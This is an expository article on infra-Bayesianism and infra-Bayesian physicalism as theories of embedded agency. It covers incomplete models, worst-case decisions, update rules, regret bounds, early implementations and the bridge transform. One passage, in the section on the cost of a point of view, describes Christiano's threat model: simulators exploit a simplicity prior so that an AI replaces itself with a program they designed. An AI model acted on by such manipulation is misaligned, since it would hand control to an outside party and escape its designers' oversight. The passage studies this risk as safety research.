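In these theories, an embedded agent's actions are part of the history it predicts. The agent can represent its hardware only through particular hypotheses, such as a universe that simulates the robot's processor and derives the robot's actions from it. Whether the agent takes damage to the processor into account depends on how it plans. Meulemans and colleagues' fully optimizing agent, like joint AIXI, plans to act sensibly even after the anvil has fallen. A one-step planner relies on its predictions of its own actions for every later turn, so it can count the damage as a loss.

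Like AIXI, both kinds of agent are unable to plan for a blow that will alter their memory. The theory also does not specify which physical object is the agent. It identifies the agent's actions by their position in a sequence of alternating actions and percepts.

The agents' computing power is unlimited too, and Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address the limits of real machines. He considered having an unlimited agent send a few bits of advice to a limited one, but concluded that the unlimited agent was too powerful for this to be interesting. He also thinks MIRI set a very demanding standard, since a complete theory of limited agents would have to provide something like the best program for every machine. He finds infra-Bayesianism, one existing approach to that problem, more promising the more he studies it.

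## Infra-Bayesian learning when no hypothesis is fully true

An agent too small to describe its whole world may still describe parts of it correctly. Someone who can't predict the weather can know that the street gets wet when it rains. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis cannot express only this knowledge, because it must assign a probability to everything the agent might observe, including the rain. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe what happens to the street when it rains without assigning a probability to rain.

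Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with MIRI, and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 in a series of forum posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy's earlier paper, *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), showed how to make predictions with hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

### Incomplete models

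An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. A set is convex if it contains every average of its members. A world satisfies the model if its true distribution is in the set. In the earlier example, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The model for that example contains every distribution with this property, however the odd-numbered bits are generated.

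A model can also restrict probabilities. Suppose a sensor has three possible readings and, three times in ten, shows one of them uniformly at random. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, wherever the sensor points. This lower bound is a correct but incomplete model of anything observed with the sensor.

A Bayesian can't achieve the same by spreading a prior over the set, because a prior over distributions averages out to a single distribution, which gives definite probabilities for the odd-numbered bits too. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy says that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, because every hypothesis they can work with does. For an incomplete model to be usable, only the part of the world it describes has to be simple.

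Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the world satisfies. This holds even if an adversary chooses the parts of the world that the models leave open, and does so in response to the forecasts. In the paired-bits example, the forecaster becomes almost certain that the next pair will match, and that the pair any fixed number of steps ahead will match too.

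The proof adapts the market from logical induction, in which gamblers bet against the forecaster's probabilities. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, who profit if the world satisfies the model and the forecasts don't. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of at least 0.6 and the forecaster says 0.4. A gambler can then pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, which is worth at least 60 cents on average if the model is true. The forecaster sets its probabilities so that the gamblers cannot make a net profit as a group. Each gambler's profit is therefore bounded, so the forecasts cannot keep violating a true model.

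The theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable probabilities exist, but this is not a practical way of finding them. (The reflective predictor's error on such rules does have a bound, but that predictor needs an oracle.)

### Choosing by the worst case

A forecaster can leave part of the world open, but an agent has to act in it anyway. Infra-Bayesian agents represent what they leave open by a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. This is a form of Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability. The agent evaluates a payoff $f$ by its lower expectation over the credal set $\Psi$,

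$$\underline{\mathbb E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb E_\mu[f],$$

and chooses the action for which this is highest. This is the maximin rule, which economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms about preferences in 1989.

Suppose a safe option is worth 0.5, and a risky one yields 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. The lower expectation of the risky option is 0.3, so the agent chooses the safe one. A Bayesian who thought every probability in that range equally likely would value the risky option at 0.6 and take it.

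The rule also favors hedging. If a coin's probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3 in the worst case, and so is a bet that pays 1 on tails. Taking half of each bet pays 0.5 however the coin lands. A Bayesian never values a mixture of two bets more than the better of the two.

An obvious objection is that this is far too pessimistic. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but it would be absurd to plan every action around that. However, an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have just one credal set. It has a list of hypotheses with prior weights, each of which is a credal set, and it takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. Its expected payoff is

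$$\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in\Psi_i}\mathbb E_\mu[f].$$

One of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. Similarly, suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky option pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and weight 1/2 to a narrower one that puts this probability between 0.8 and 0.9. The risky option is now worth 0.3/2 + 0.8/2 = 0.55, so the agent takes it.

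The agent can do better still if it has time to learn. Suppose it makes this choice 1,000 times, and the risky option's probability can change between rounds within the limits of whichever hypothesis is true. Playing safe every time earns 500 under either hypothesis. Taking the risk every time earns at least 800 under the narrow hypothesis but perhaps only 300 under the broad one, for an average of 550. A better plan is to take the risk until total earnings fall 50 below what 0.8 per round would have earned, then play safe from then on. Under the narrow hypothesis, this shortfall is very unlikely, so the plan still earns about 800. Under the broad one, the worst case is a probability of 0.3 from the start. The agent then earns about 30 in the first 100 rounds or so, switches to playing safe, and earns another 450. The average of 800 and 480 is 640, only slightly less than the 650 it could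 expect if it knew from the start which hypothesis was true.

Learning thus narrows the range over which the agent assumes the worst. The objection still applies where the agent has no narrower hypothesis that is true. People don't usually assume that everything they can't predict or control will turn out as badly as possible, and an agent that does will miss opportunities.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

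The maximin rule causes trouble when the agent observes something partway through a plan. Suppose a slot machine is either stingy, paying 1 with probability 0.3, or generous, paying 1 with probability 0.9. The agent assigns no probability to either type. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent can play the machine or take a safe 0.5. On tails, it has no choice and receives 1 if the machine is stingy and nothing if it is generous. The table gives the expected payoff of each plan before the toss.

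| Plan for heads | Stingy machine | Generous machine | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Play the machine | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The agent should plan to play the machine. The payment on tails already compensates the agent if the machine is stingy, so the agent does better by improving its result if the machine is generous.

Now the coin lands heads. The simplest way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it separately. This removes the tails branch from both distributions. The safe option is then worth 0.5 and the machine 0.3 in the worst case, so the agent abandons its plan. But it has learned nothing about the machine, because heads was equally likely for either type of machine.

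Kosoy and Appel solve this problem by attaching two nonnegative numbers, $\lambda$ and $b$, to each probability distribution $\mu$. The resulting pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$ is called an a-measure, and it gives a payoff $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$. An infradistribution is, roughly, a closed convex set of a-measures, and the agent again uses the lowest value that any member of the set gives $f$. The set must also satisfy some technical conditions, and the general theory allows some measures with negative parts. A credal set is the special case in which every $\lambda$ is 1 and every $b$ is 0.

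Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\bigr).$$

Here $L$ is 1 on the branches that fit the observation and 0 on the others, so $\mu L$ is $\mu$ restricted to the branches that fit. The function $g$ gives the agent's payoff in the other branches, and $\mu(\cdot)$ denotes an expected value. The update therefore adds the expected payoff from the excluded branches to the offset $b$.

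In the example, both distributions start with $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. After heads, half of each distribution remains. The offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the stingy machine and 0 for the generous one. Playing the machine is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65 if it is stingy and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if it is generous. The safe option is worth 0.75 and 0.25, respectively. These values match the table, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the set so that certain payoffs of 0 and 1 are worth 0 and 1. Here it doubles every value, so the two worst cases become 0.9 and 0.5, in the same order as before.

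When the set contains only one a-measure, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot affect the choice. The rule then reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, so the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is the use of this rule in a theory of learning agents.

One can object that the payment on tails is irrelevant after the coin has landed heads. The same dispute arises in counterfactual mugging, where a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and, on heads, asks the agent for \$100. On tails it pays the agent \$1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns \$499,950 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying loses \$100. Kosoy thinks the agent should pay, as updateless decision theory recommends. Someone who thinks only future consequences should count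 will reject both this conclusion and the update rule.

Because $g$ depends on the agent's goals and on what it would have done in the other branches, two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence can end up with different infradistributions under this rule. This is odd for a theory of induction, since in Bayesian learning what an agent should believe does not depend on its goals.

### Worlds that contain a predictor

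An agent cannot fully model a world that contains something able to predict it. Reflective oracles avoid this problem by giving the agent and the predictor access to the same oracle, which Kosoy considers a strange assumption because they must agree on the oracle in advance. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead leave the prediction unspecified.

In Newcomb's problem, a clear box contains \$1 and an opaque box contains either \$10 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A perfect predictor has put the \$10 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. An agent that just assumes the worst about the contents values the opaque box at nothing and both boxes together at \$1, so it takes both.

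Kosoy modifies the hypothesis so that an agent who proves the prediction wrong receives an infinite reward. No experience can contradict this, because a perfect predictor is never wrong. The payoffs are now as follows.

| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| **Takes both** | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

The worst case is always a correct prediction, so the agent takes one box without having to simulate the predictor. In a later version of the theory, Kosoy and Appel replace the infinite reward with an empty credal set, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent makes the same choice.

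The method fails when a wrong prediction prevents the situation that would test it. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to leave the \$1 behind after seeing that box full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the agent finds an empty box and never gets to prove the prediction wrong. The worst case is then an empty box, whatever the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel can repair this by having the agent sometimes act at random, or by giving impossible situations an infinitely small probability. Kosoy describes both repairs as a little "hacky". One could also argue that a problem is unfair if it penalizes an agent for what it would do in a situation that never arises.

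### Regret bounds

A measure of how well an infra-Bayesian agent learns must allow for the parts of the world that its hypotheses leave open. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced such a measure for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options ("arms") and sees the result of each choice. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended it to a much wider class of problems.

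In each of $T$ rounds, their agent takes an action $a$, sees an observation $o$ and works out its reward $r(a,o)$, which is between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to every action. An environment $\theta$ is consistent with $M$, written $\theta\models M$, if the distribution of observations after each action $a$ is always in $M(a)$. The environment may choose from this set as it likes, even in response to everything the agent has done. Let $f^M(a)$ be the worst-case expected reward of action $a$. The regret of an algorithm $\pi$ is

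$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\models M}\Bigl(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

Regret here is the difference between what the agent earns and what someone could guarantee if they knew the true model but not what the environment will do within it. If the agent has only the broad hypothesis about the safe and risky options, that person can guarantee 0.5 per round, or 500 over 1,000 rounds. An agent that earns 480 has a regret of 20. If the risky option pays with probability 0.9 every time, an agent that always chooses the safe option still has no regret, although it could have earned 400 more on average.

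Appel and Kosoy accept this modest standard because, in some environments of this kind, any learner's regret relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The standard is more demanding when the list contains several true models, because an agent with low regret on all of them earns about as much as the most favorable one guarantees. If "between 0.8 and 0.9" is on the list and is true, the agent must earn close to 0.8 per round.

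Appel and Kosoy's general result concerns how much an agent might lose in a round from which it learns little. A good action should either earn nearly the guaranteed reward or help distinguish between the models. Broad models complicate this, because data that fit "the chance is 0.6" can never refute "the chance is between 0.3 and 0.9". They therefore measure how far the agent's current belief extends outside a model, and count the distance as zero if the belief is entirely inside it. Their upper and lower bounds on regret differ, but are close enough to determine which classes of models allow regret to grow more slowly than $T$ by a factor of some fixed positive power of $T$.

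For an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of length $H$, they prove a bound of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $T$ is now the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound is 10 times as large and the old one about 22 times, so the new one is better in the long run. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient.

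These theorems assume that at least one model on the list is correct about whatever it describes, which is weaker than assuming that one hypothesis fully describes the world. They also require a known reward function and constraints that stay the same in every round, whatever has happened before. Nothing the agent does in one round or episode can therefore reduce the reward it can get in the next, so the theorems do not cover the anvil problem.

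### Fast learners and hard problems

An agent that is part of its world also needs an algorithm it has enough computing power to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe one for a special case. ("Robust bandits" is Appel and Kosoy's newer name for imprecise bandits.) Both the arms and the outcomes are points in a ball, the reward is a linear function of the two, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. For example, the arm might be a heater setting $x$ and the outcome a pair of temperature and humidity. The hypothesis "the average temperature is $20+5x$" leaves the humidity unspecified.

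The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible. It finds each arm's lowest reward in that region and plays the arm whose lowest reward is highest. The region starts very small and grows only when results fall outside it, so the learner at first underestimates how bad the worst cases can be. It is therefore optimistic about arms it does not yet understand, and it tries them. If an adversary never uses some of its freedom, the learner never discovers that freedom, but this does no harm.

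In a simple version, the learner plays one arm for a block of $n$ rounds, averages the outcomes, and enlarges the region if the average is outside it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are about $\log n$ of them, and each adds at most about $n$ to the regret. In the other blocks, the error in the average adds about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. Total regret over $T$ rounds is therefore about $n\log n+T/\sqrt n$. Choosing $n=T^{2/3}$ makes $n$ and $T/\sqrt n$ equal and gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For a million rounds, this means blocks of 10,000.

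A better version checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence against the current region is strong enough. This reduces regret to about $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 for a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. According to Kosoy and Pathak, the AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when they gave it their notes. No learner can do better than order $\sqrt T$, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit is known. The improved version runs in time polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem.

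Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This happens if the outcomes fill a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the arms fill a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard. The known fast algorithm therefore covers only a narrow class of worlds, which have no memory from one round to the next.

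### A first implementation

In a 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. The learner handles only decisions with finitely many outcomes, in environments whose state doesn't change. To keep the calculations small, it stores only the corners of each infradistribution. If a probability could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, for example, it stores only those two endpoints, because the worst case is always at one of them.

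When Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems. They then tested it on two arms whose chances of giving a reward could change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a reward. At any step, this chance is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 below that of the better arm, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 below. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

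The most informative experiment is a two-armed bandit problem with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky, and the infra-Bayesian agent did not. Some Bayesian agents chose greedily and others used Thompson sampling. The table gives total regret relative to the best policy given knowledge of the true world.

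| Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99% of worlds risky** | | | |
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| Thompson sampling, prior 99% risky | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| **1% of worlds risky** | | | |
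| Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior and no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. Pulling the worse arm 99 times would produce the same regret, so the agent almost never risked the better one. Assuming the worst protected the agent against a wrong prior here, but it led to high regret when the danger was rare.

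The Bayesian agents had both safe and risky worlds among their hypotheses, and their only error was giving them the wrong weights, so the experiment does not test learning in a world that no hypothesis fully describes.

In Newcomb's problem, with the same payoffs of \$1 and \$10, the agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy $\alpha$ was above 55% and both boxes when it was below. This is correct, because taking one box is worth $10\alpha$ and taking both is worth $10(1-\alpha)+1$, which are equal at $\alpha=0.55$. Aryal and colleagues say that the agent makes the optimal choice "for the correct reason". However, they had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn or leave unspecified. Any program that compared policies using the same information would have made the same choice.

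Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended the agent to decisions with several steps, continuous states or large sets of hypotheses. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Still a Cartesian agent

Infra-Bayesianism partly answers the fifth of the 2015 questions, how an agent can reason about a world too large for it to compute. Soares's bounded predictor ruled out every world that contained it. An infra-Bayesian agent of the same size can learn and use the hypothesis "the lamp lights up when I press the switch", which can be true in a world that contains the agent. The world no longer has to be simpler than the agent, although the hypotheses still do.

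The theorems leave the choice of hypotheses to the designer. Kosoy's forecaster works with any countable list, and Appel and Kosoy's bounds depend on the class of models supplied. One could weight the models by description length, as Solomonoff did, but this would be a prior over partial descriptions of what the agent will see, whereas the 2015 question was about a prior over worlds that contain the agent.

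The agent is also still Cartesian. Each hypothesis takes an action as input and returns a set of distributions over observations, and goals are functions of the same actions and observations. Even the treatment of predictors, which partly addresses question 4, assumes we already know which actions are the agent's. Kosoy said in 2021 that she planned to apply the theory to embedded agency. The result, infra-Bayesian physicalism, starts from hypotheses about the physical world and the computations it runs, and is meant to identify the agent among those computations.

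## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in November 2021 as a formal theory of naturalized induction. Each hypothesis describes both a physical world, from no particular point of view, and the results of computations. The agent finds itself by working out where in that world its own program is running. Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism", because a description of physics has no meaning in it without beliefs about computations.

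She had worked on the problem for years. Under the name Squark, she wrote *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, which gave agents a rough "innate model" of a universe containing them. In a later version, an agent's intelligence is the value of the decision to create it. Its creator makes this decision in an idealized universe where the agent is Cartesian, but the payoff comes from an ordinary universe. Only logical facts connect the two universes. These metrics used ordinary probabilities for logical facts, whereas the new theory uses Knightian uncertainty.

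### The cost of a point of view

A Cartesian hypothesis must predict what the agent will observe, so it needs a bridge rule as well as laws of physics. Kosoy and Appel suspect that the bridge rule is usually longer than the laws. If so, a simplicity prior gives the true hypothesis very little weight, even if the laws of physics are simple.

Kosoy describes an odd consequence of the Cartesian view in a podcast interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel turns black. For a Cartesian agent, "all pixels black" is a very simple event, so it takes few extra bits to add a rule that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes when this happens. If the rule takes 20 bits, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and the agent gets no evidence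 against it until the camera is covered. Described in terms of particles, a camera under a towel is extremely complicated, so a law of physics that made an exception for it might need many thousands of extra bits.

A Cartesian agent also can't reason about where it came from, because its hypotheses begin with its first observation. It can't favor the theory of evolution for explaining why observers exist.

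One of Kosoy's examples is an argument by Paul Christiano. Intelligent beings in some simple universe might simulate our AI and record its observations somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. "I am in that simulation" could then be a shorter hypothesis for the AI than "I am behind this camera on Earth". If it is 100 bits shorter, it has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the weight. The simulators could predict everything correctly until a moment of their choosing, and then lead the AI to expect a disaster unless it replaces itself with a program they designed. The AI would replace itself before the prediction proved false. Kosoy admits that this sounds absurd but finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. She and Appel expect a physicalist agent to be less vulnerable, because the true hypothesis no longer has to include a long bridge rule, but they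 don't claim that it would be immune.

Kosoy and Appel argue that a bridge rule can be slow to learn even though it takes a limited number of bits and Solomonoff induction makes few errors per bit. Once an agent has to act, they say, learning time can grow much faster than description length. A six-digit password takes only about 20 bits to describe, but an agent that has to guess it may need a million attempts.

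### Hypotheses about computation and physics

A physicalist hypothesis covers two kinds of fact. The first is what programs output. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of "computational universes", each a table that lists an output for every program under consideration. Nearly all of these tables contain errors, but the agent has not run most of the programs, so it doesn't know which table is right. The tables also list outputs for programs that never stop, which is harmless because no observation can contradict those entries.

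The second kind of fact is the state of the physical world, or its whole history. The set of possible physical states, $\Phi$, may differ between hypotheses, since one might be about particles and another about quantum fields. For simplicity, Kosoy and Appel assume that all these sets are finite and that the agent's life has a fixed maximum length.

A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a convex set of "contributions" on pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ is a physical state. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its weights may add up to less than 1. If a contribution is in the set, so is every smaller one, and at least one member has a total weight of exactly 1. The theory uses losses instead of rewards, so the worst case is now the highest expected loss in the set.

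The two kinds of fact usually depend on each other. For example, if a laptop is about to print the 87,653rd digit of π, an agent may know neither the digit nor what will appear on the screen, but be sure that the two will match. This connection is what it means for the laptop to compute the digit. Kosoy told Filan that a universe runs a program if a different output from the program would make the universe look different.

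This deals with Soares's worry that an ordinary clock might count as running every program. The clock would tick the same way no matter what a program outputs, so its ticking is no evidence that it runs the program.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform formalizes this idea by adding to each pair $(y,x)$ a set $\alpha$ of the computational universes consistent with the physical state. The world runs a program if every universe in $\alpha$ gives the same output for it. If the outputs differ, the world runs only part of the program or none of it. For instance, a screen that shows only whether the digit of π is even leaves several digits possible.

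The transform of $\Theta$, written $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, is the set of all contributions $\theta$ on triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ that satisfy two conditions. The first is that $\theta$ gives weight only to triples in which $y\in\alpha$, since the world can't rule out the mathematics that is actually true. The second is that, for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to itself,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\,y\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta.$$

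The operations apply from right to left. First, $(s\times\mathrm{id})_*$ replaces each $y$ with $s(y)$ and leaves $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. Next, $\chi_{\,y\in\alpha}$ deletes the weight of every triple whose new $y$ is not in $\alpha$. Finally, $\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}$ drops $\alpha$. The result must be a contribution that the original hypothesis allows. This means that changing the mathematics in any way that the physical state leaves open does not contradict the hypothesis.

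In a small example, one program outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of one bit. In World A the bit equals the program's output. In World B the bit is always 0. In both worlds the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. If each pair lists the output and then the bit, World A therefore allows any weights on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and World B allows any weights on (0, 0) and (1, 0).

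Suppose that in World A the output is 0, the bit is 0 and the physical state leaves both outputs open, so $\alpha=\{0,1\}$. Let $s$ change every output to 1. Since 1 is in $\alpha$, the triple is kept and becomes the pair (1, 0), which World A forbids, so the triple must have zero weight. If $\alpha$ is $\{0\}$ instead, the new output is outside $\alpha$, so the triple's weight is dropped and this $s$ doesn't rule the triple out. The table gives the result for each triple that at least one of the worlds could allow, and for one triple that neither allows.

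| Output | Outputs left open | Bit | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only | 0 | allowed | allowed |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | forbidden | allowed |
| 1 | 1 only | 1 | allowed | forbidden |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1 | 1 only | 0 | forbidden | allowed |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | forbidden | allowed |

Every triple allowed in World A leaves only the true output open, so World A certainly runs the program. World B allows both kinds of triple, so it may or may not run the program.

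In an intermediate case, the bit copies the output with probability 0.6 and otherwise comes from a coin toss, so it equals the output 80% of the time. The bit's distributions under the two possible outputs overlap by 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the transform assigns to the program not running.

Mixing hypotheses can hide a computation. In World A the bit reveals the output, as it does in a world where the bit is always the opposite of the output. But if a coin toss decides between these two worlds and leaves no record, a bit of 0 is compatible with either output. Hypotheses in an agent's prior are meant to be separate theories, so combining them should not hide what each one reveals. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis on its own, drop its physical states and only then average the results using the prior weights.

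### Why ordinary probabilities don't work

The transform needs Knightian uncertainty about outputs. Take World B again, but let the agent assign a probability of exactly 1/2 to each output. If a contribution with total weight 1 left both outputs open with some positive probability, one could change every 0 to a 1, or every 1 to a 0, wherever this is permitted. At least one of these changes would push the probability of an output above 1/2, which the hypothesis forbids. Every contribution with total weight 1 must therefore leave only the true output open. The program counts as running, although the bit has nothing to do with it. (Contributions with a smaller total can leave both outputs open, but only with a weight of up to 1/2.)

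The same happens with any fact that the agent already knows. If its hypothesis includes 7 × 9 = 63, that hypothesis rules out every other answer, so every physical state counts as computing 7 × 9. This casts doubt on whether there is an objective fact about which computations the world is running, because two agents who know different amounts of mathematics could disagree about the same rock. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent's knowledge is part of the physical world, so once an agent knows the answer, the world does contain it. Anyone who knows that the agent is rational and has learned the answer would have to agree. Kosoy and Appel list a proper theory of such agreement as an open problem.

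### Finding the agent and comparing its policies

The agent's own program $G$ takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. The agent can refer to its own code, so it can ask under which hypotheses the world runs $G$, and on which histories. In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It first supposes that it would lift its left hand on seeing one, then supposes that it would lift its right hand instead. If the physical world under the hypothesis differs between the two cases, the world runs $G$ on a history that includes a red room, so someone with the agent's program is seeing one.

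A hypothesis can therefore predict that the agent exists once, not at all, or with several different histories. The agent can ignore a hypothesis under which it doesn't exist, because its choices make no difference there. A hypothesis under which every possible history occurs usually matters little too, because the same histories occur whatever the agent does. So the agent's choices depend more on hypotheses that explain its existence.

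One difficulty with the prior over worlds that Soares asked for was whether a thousand copies of an agent should count for more than one. A physicalist agent treats a world that runs its program on a given history once the same as a world that does so a thousand times. Kosoy told Filan that there may be no fact about how many copies there are. Two servers running the program in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether one machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors counts as one copy or two.

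To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent keeps only the contributions in which $G$ behaves as $\pi$ prescribes, and takes the highest expected loss among them:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\pi)=\max_{\theta\,:\;\operatorname{supp}\theta\subseteq C^\pi}\;\sum_{(y,\alpha)}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha).$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over the transformed prior, $C^\pi$ is the set of pairs $(y,\alpha)$ consistent with the policy, and $L$ is the agent's loss function. If a predictor elsewhere in the world also runs $G$, changing the policy changes both the prediction and the action. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), an extension of the theory, calls this functional decision theory.

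The agent must also be uncertain about its own choices. If it were sure that it would press left, the only contribution consistent with pressing right would be the one with no weight anywhere. That contribution has an expected loss of zero, so pressing right would look perfect to the agent.

Kosoy and Appel define $C^\pi$ by requiring $G$ to follow the policy only on histories in which the world really ran the agent at each earlier step and the agent really chose the recorded actions. Any results the agent has read off its computer must also be correct. A history can include sleep, because it resumes where it stopped. If the requirement covered every history, the agent would be responsible for copies that someone had started up with false memories. It could then never be sure that its own memories were genuine, so it could never learn from them. The definition is provisional, and Kosoy and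 Appel expect to justify it by proving that agents that use it can learn.

The theory also has a score for agents. Let $G^*$ be the policy that program $G$ actually carries out, and let $\xi$ be some standard distribution over policies, such as a simplicity prior. The agent's "physicalist intelligence" is

$$g(G)=-\log\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\bigl[\mathrm{Loss}(\pi)\le\mathrm{Loss}(G^*)\bigr].$$

If one policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, the agent's score is 10, using base-2 logarithms. There is no equivalent of AIXI here, because an uncomputable agent has no source code for the world to run and so has no defined score. Kosoy and Appel think that computable agents can achieve arbitrarily high scores given unlimited time, but they have not proved it.

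Translating ordinary Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist ones provides a check on the theory. If the world runs the agent only on the history it actually experiences, a selfish physicalist agent provably expects the same loss from each policy as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent. This still holds if the agent has a computer, provided that the computer's other programs are not connected with the agent's behaviour. The equivalence fails when a predictor simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, because a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulation as something it experiences.

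AIXI would not necessarily discover all this by itself, even though Solomonoff's prior dominates every computable prior, because a physicalist prior written in Cartesian terms has to include the agent's source code, and AIXI has none. More generally, Kosoy and Appel argue that a very intelligent Cartesian agent with a prior like Solomonoff's must have a long program, so it gives physicalism little weight and takes a long time to learn it. Kosoy later noticed a way around this for agents with their own computers. If the computer can run a short version of the agent's program, the agent can use that version to state the physicalist hypothesis briefly.

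### Goals about computations

An agent whose hypotheses use different kinds of physical state can't define its goals in terms of any one of them. Kosoy and Appel therefore use a loss $L(y,\alpha)$ that depends only on what programs output and which of them the world runs. Adding a rule for finding diamonds or people in each kind of physics would have introduced another bridge, with the same problems.

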